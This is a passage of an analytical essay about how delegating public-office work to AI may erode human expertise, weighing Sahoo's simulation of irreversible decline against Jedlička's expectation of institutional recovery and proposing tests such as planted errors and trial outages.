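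The best argument for delegation is that it can free people to learn something more valuable. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* notes that people may lose practice at a task while becoming better supervisors of it. The benefits office might be safer with 300 experts who could spot a faulty rule within days than with 500 people who could process claims by hand. A good report would have to let the office make that case and change its minimum. But the office should prove it with planted errors and a trial outage, because an office whose staff approve everything could also claim that they supervise.

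### The case that warnings come too late

Sahoo is much more pessimistic about choice. He argues that AI systems built to hold attention make short, emotional crises seem more urgent than slow problems. Institutions then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, until they have no one left who can plan ahead or challenge AI. Finally, the values written into AI systems stay fixed while people's values change. Each step looks sensible to the institution taking it, and elections continue throughout.

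In his simulation, capacity falls too low for recovery to be feasible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Registers of objections and similar safeguards delay this but do not prevent it. He argues that recovery becomes infeasible because retraining people competes for money with AI that already does the work, as it would in the benefits office by year 10.

The simulation is weak evidence for the claim that decline is inevitable. Its main equation reduces capacity through delegation and disuse but includes no way to rebuild it, so capacity can only stay level or fall. In the benefits office, adding 50 recruits a year raises the long-run number of trained staff from zero to 500. Sahoo also cites a fall in American federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. But he says the $150 billion was about 86%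 of all federal spending, which cannot be right for a budget of well over $2 trillion. AI also had little to do with the period he studied. He acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough to validate the theory and that real institutions can change abruptly.

His account of incentives is more convincing than his timetable. British chancellors have repeatedly postponed difficult decisions, and a manager under pressure to cut costs could do the same with training. Sahoo and Jedlička disagree mainly about whether institutions recover once people notice the damage, and the proposed report would gradually collect evidence on this. If most offices that fell below their minimum recovered within about three years, the time needed to recruit and train staff, Jedlička's expectation of resistance and correction would look sound. If most stayed below it after ministers had promised to act, Sahoo's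 fear would deserve much more weight, and lawmakers would have reason to stop further delegation until the offices had rebuilt their staff.
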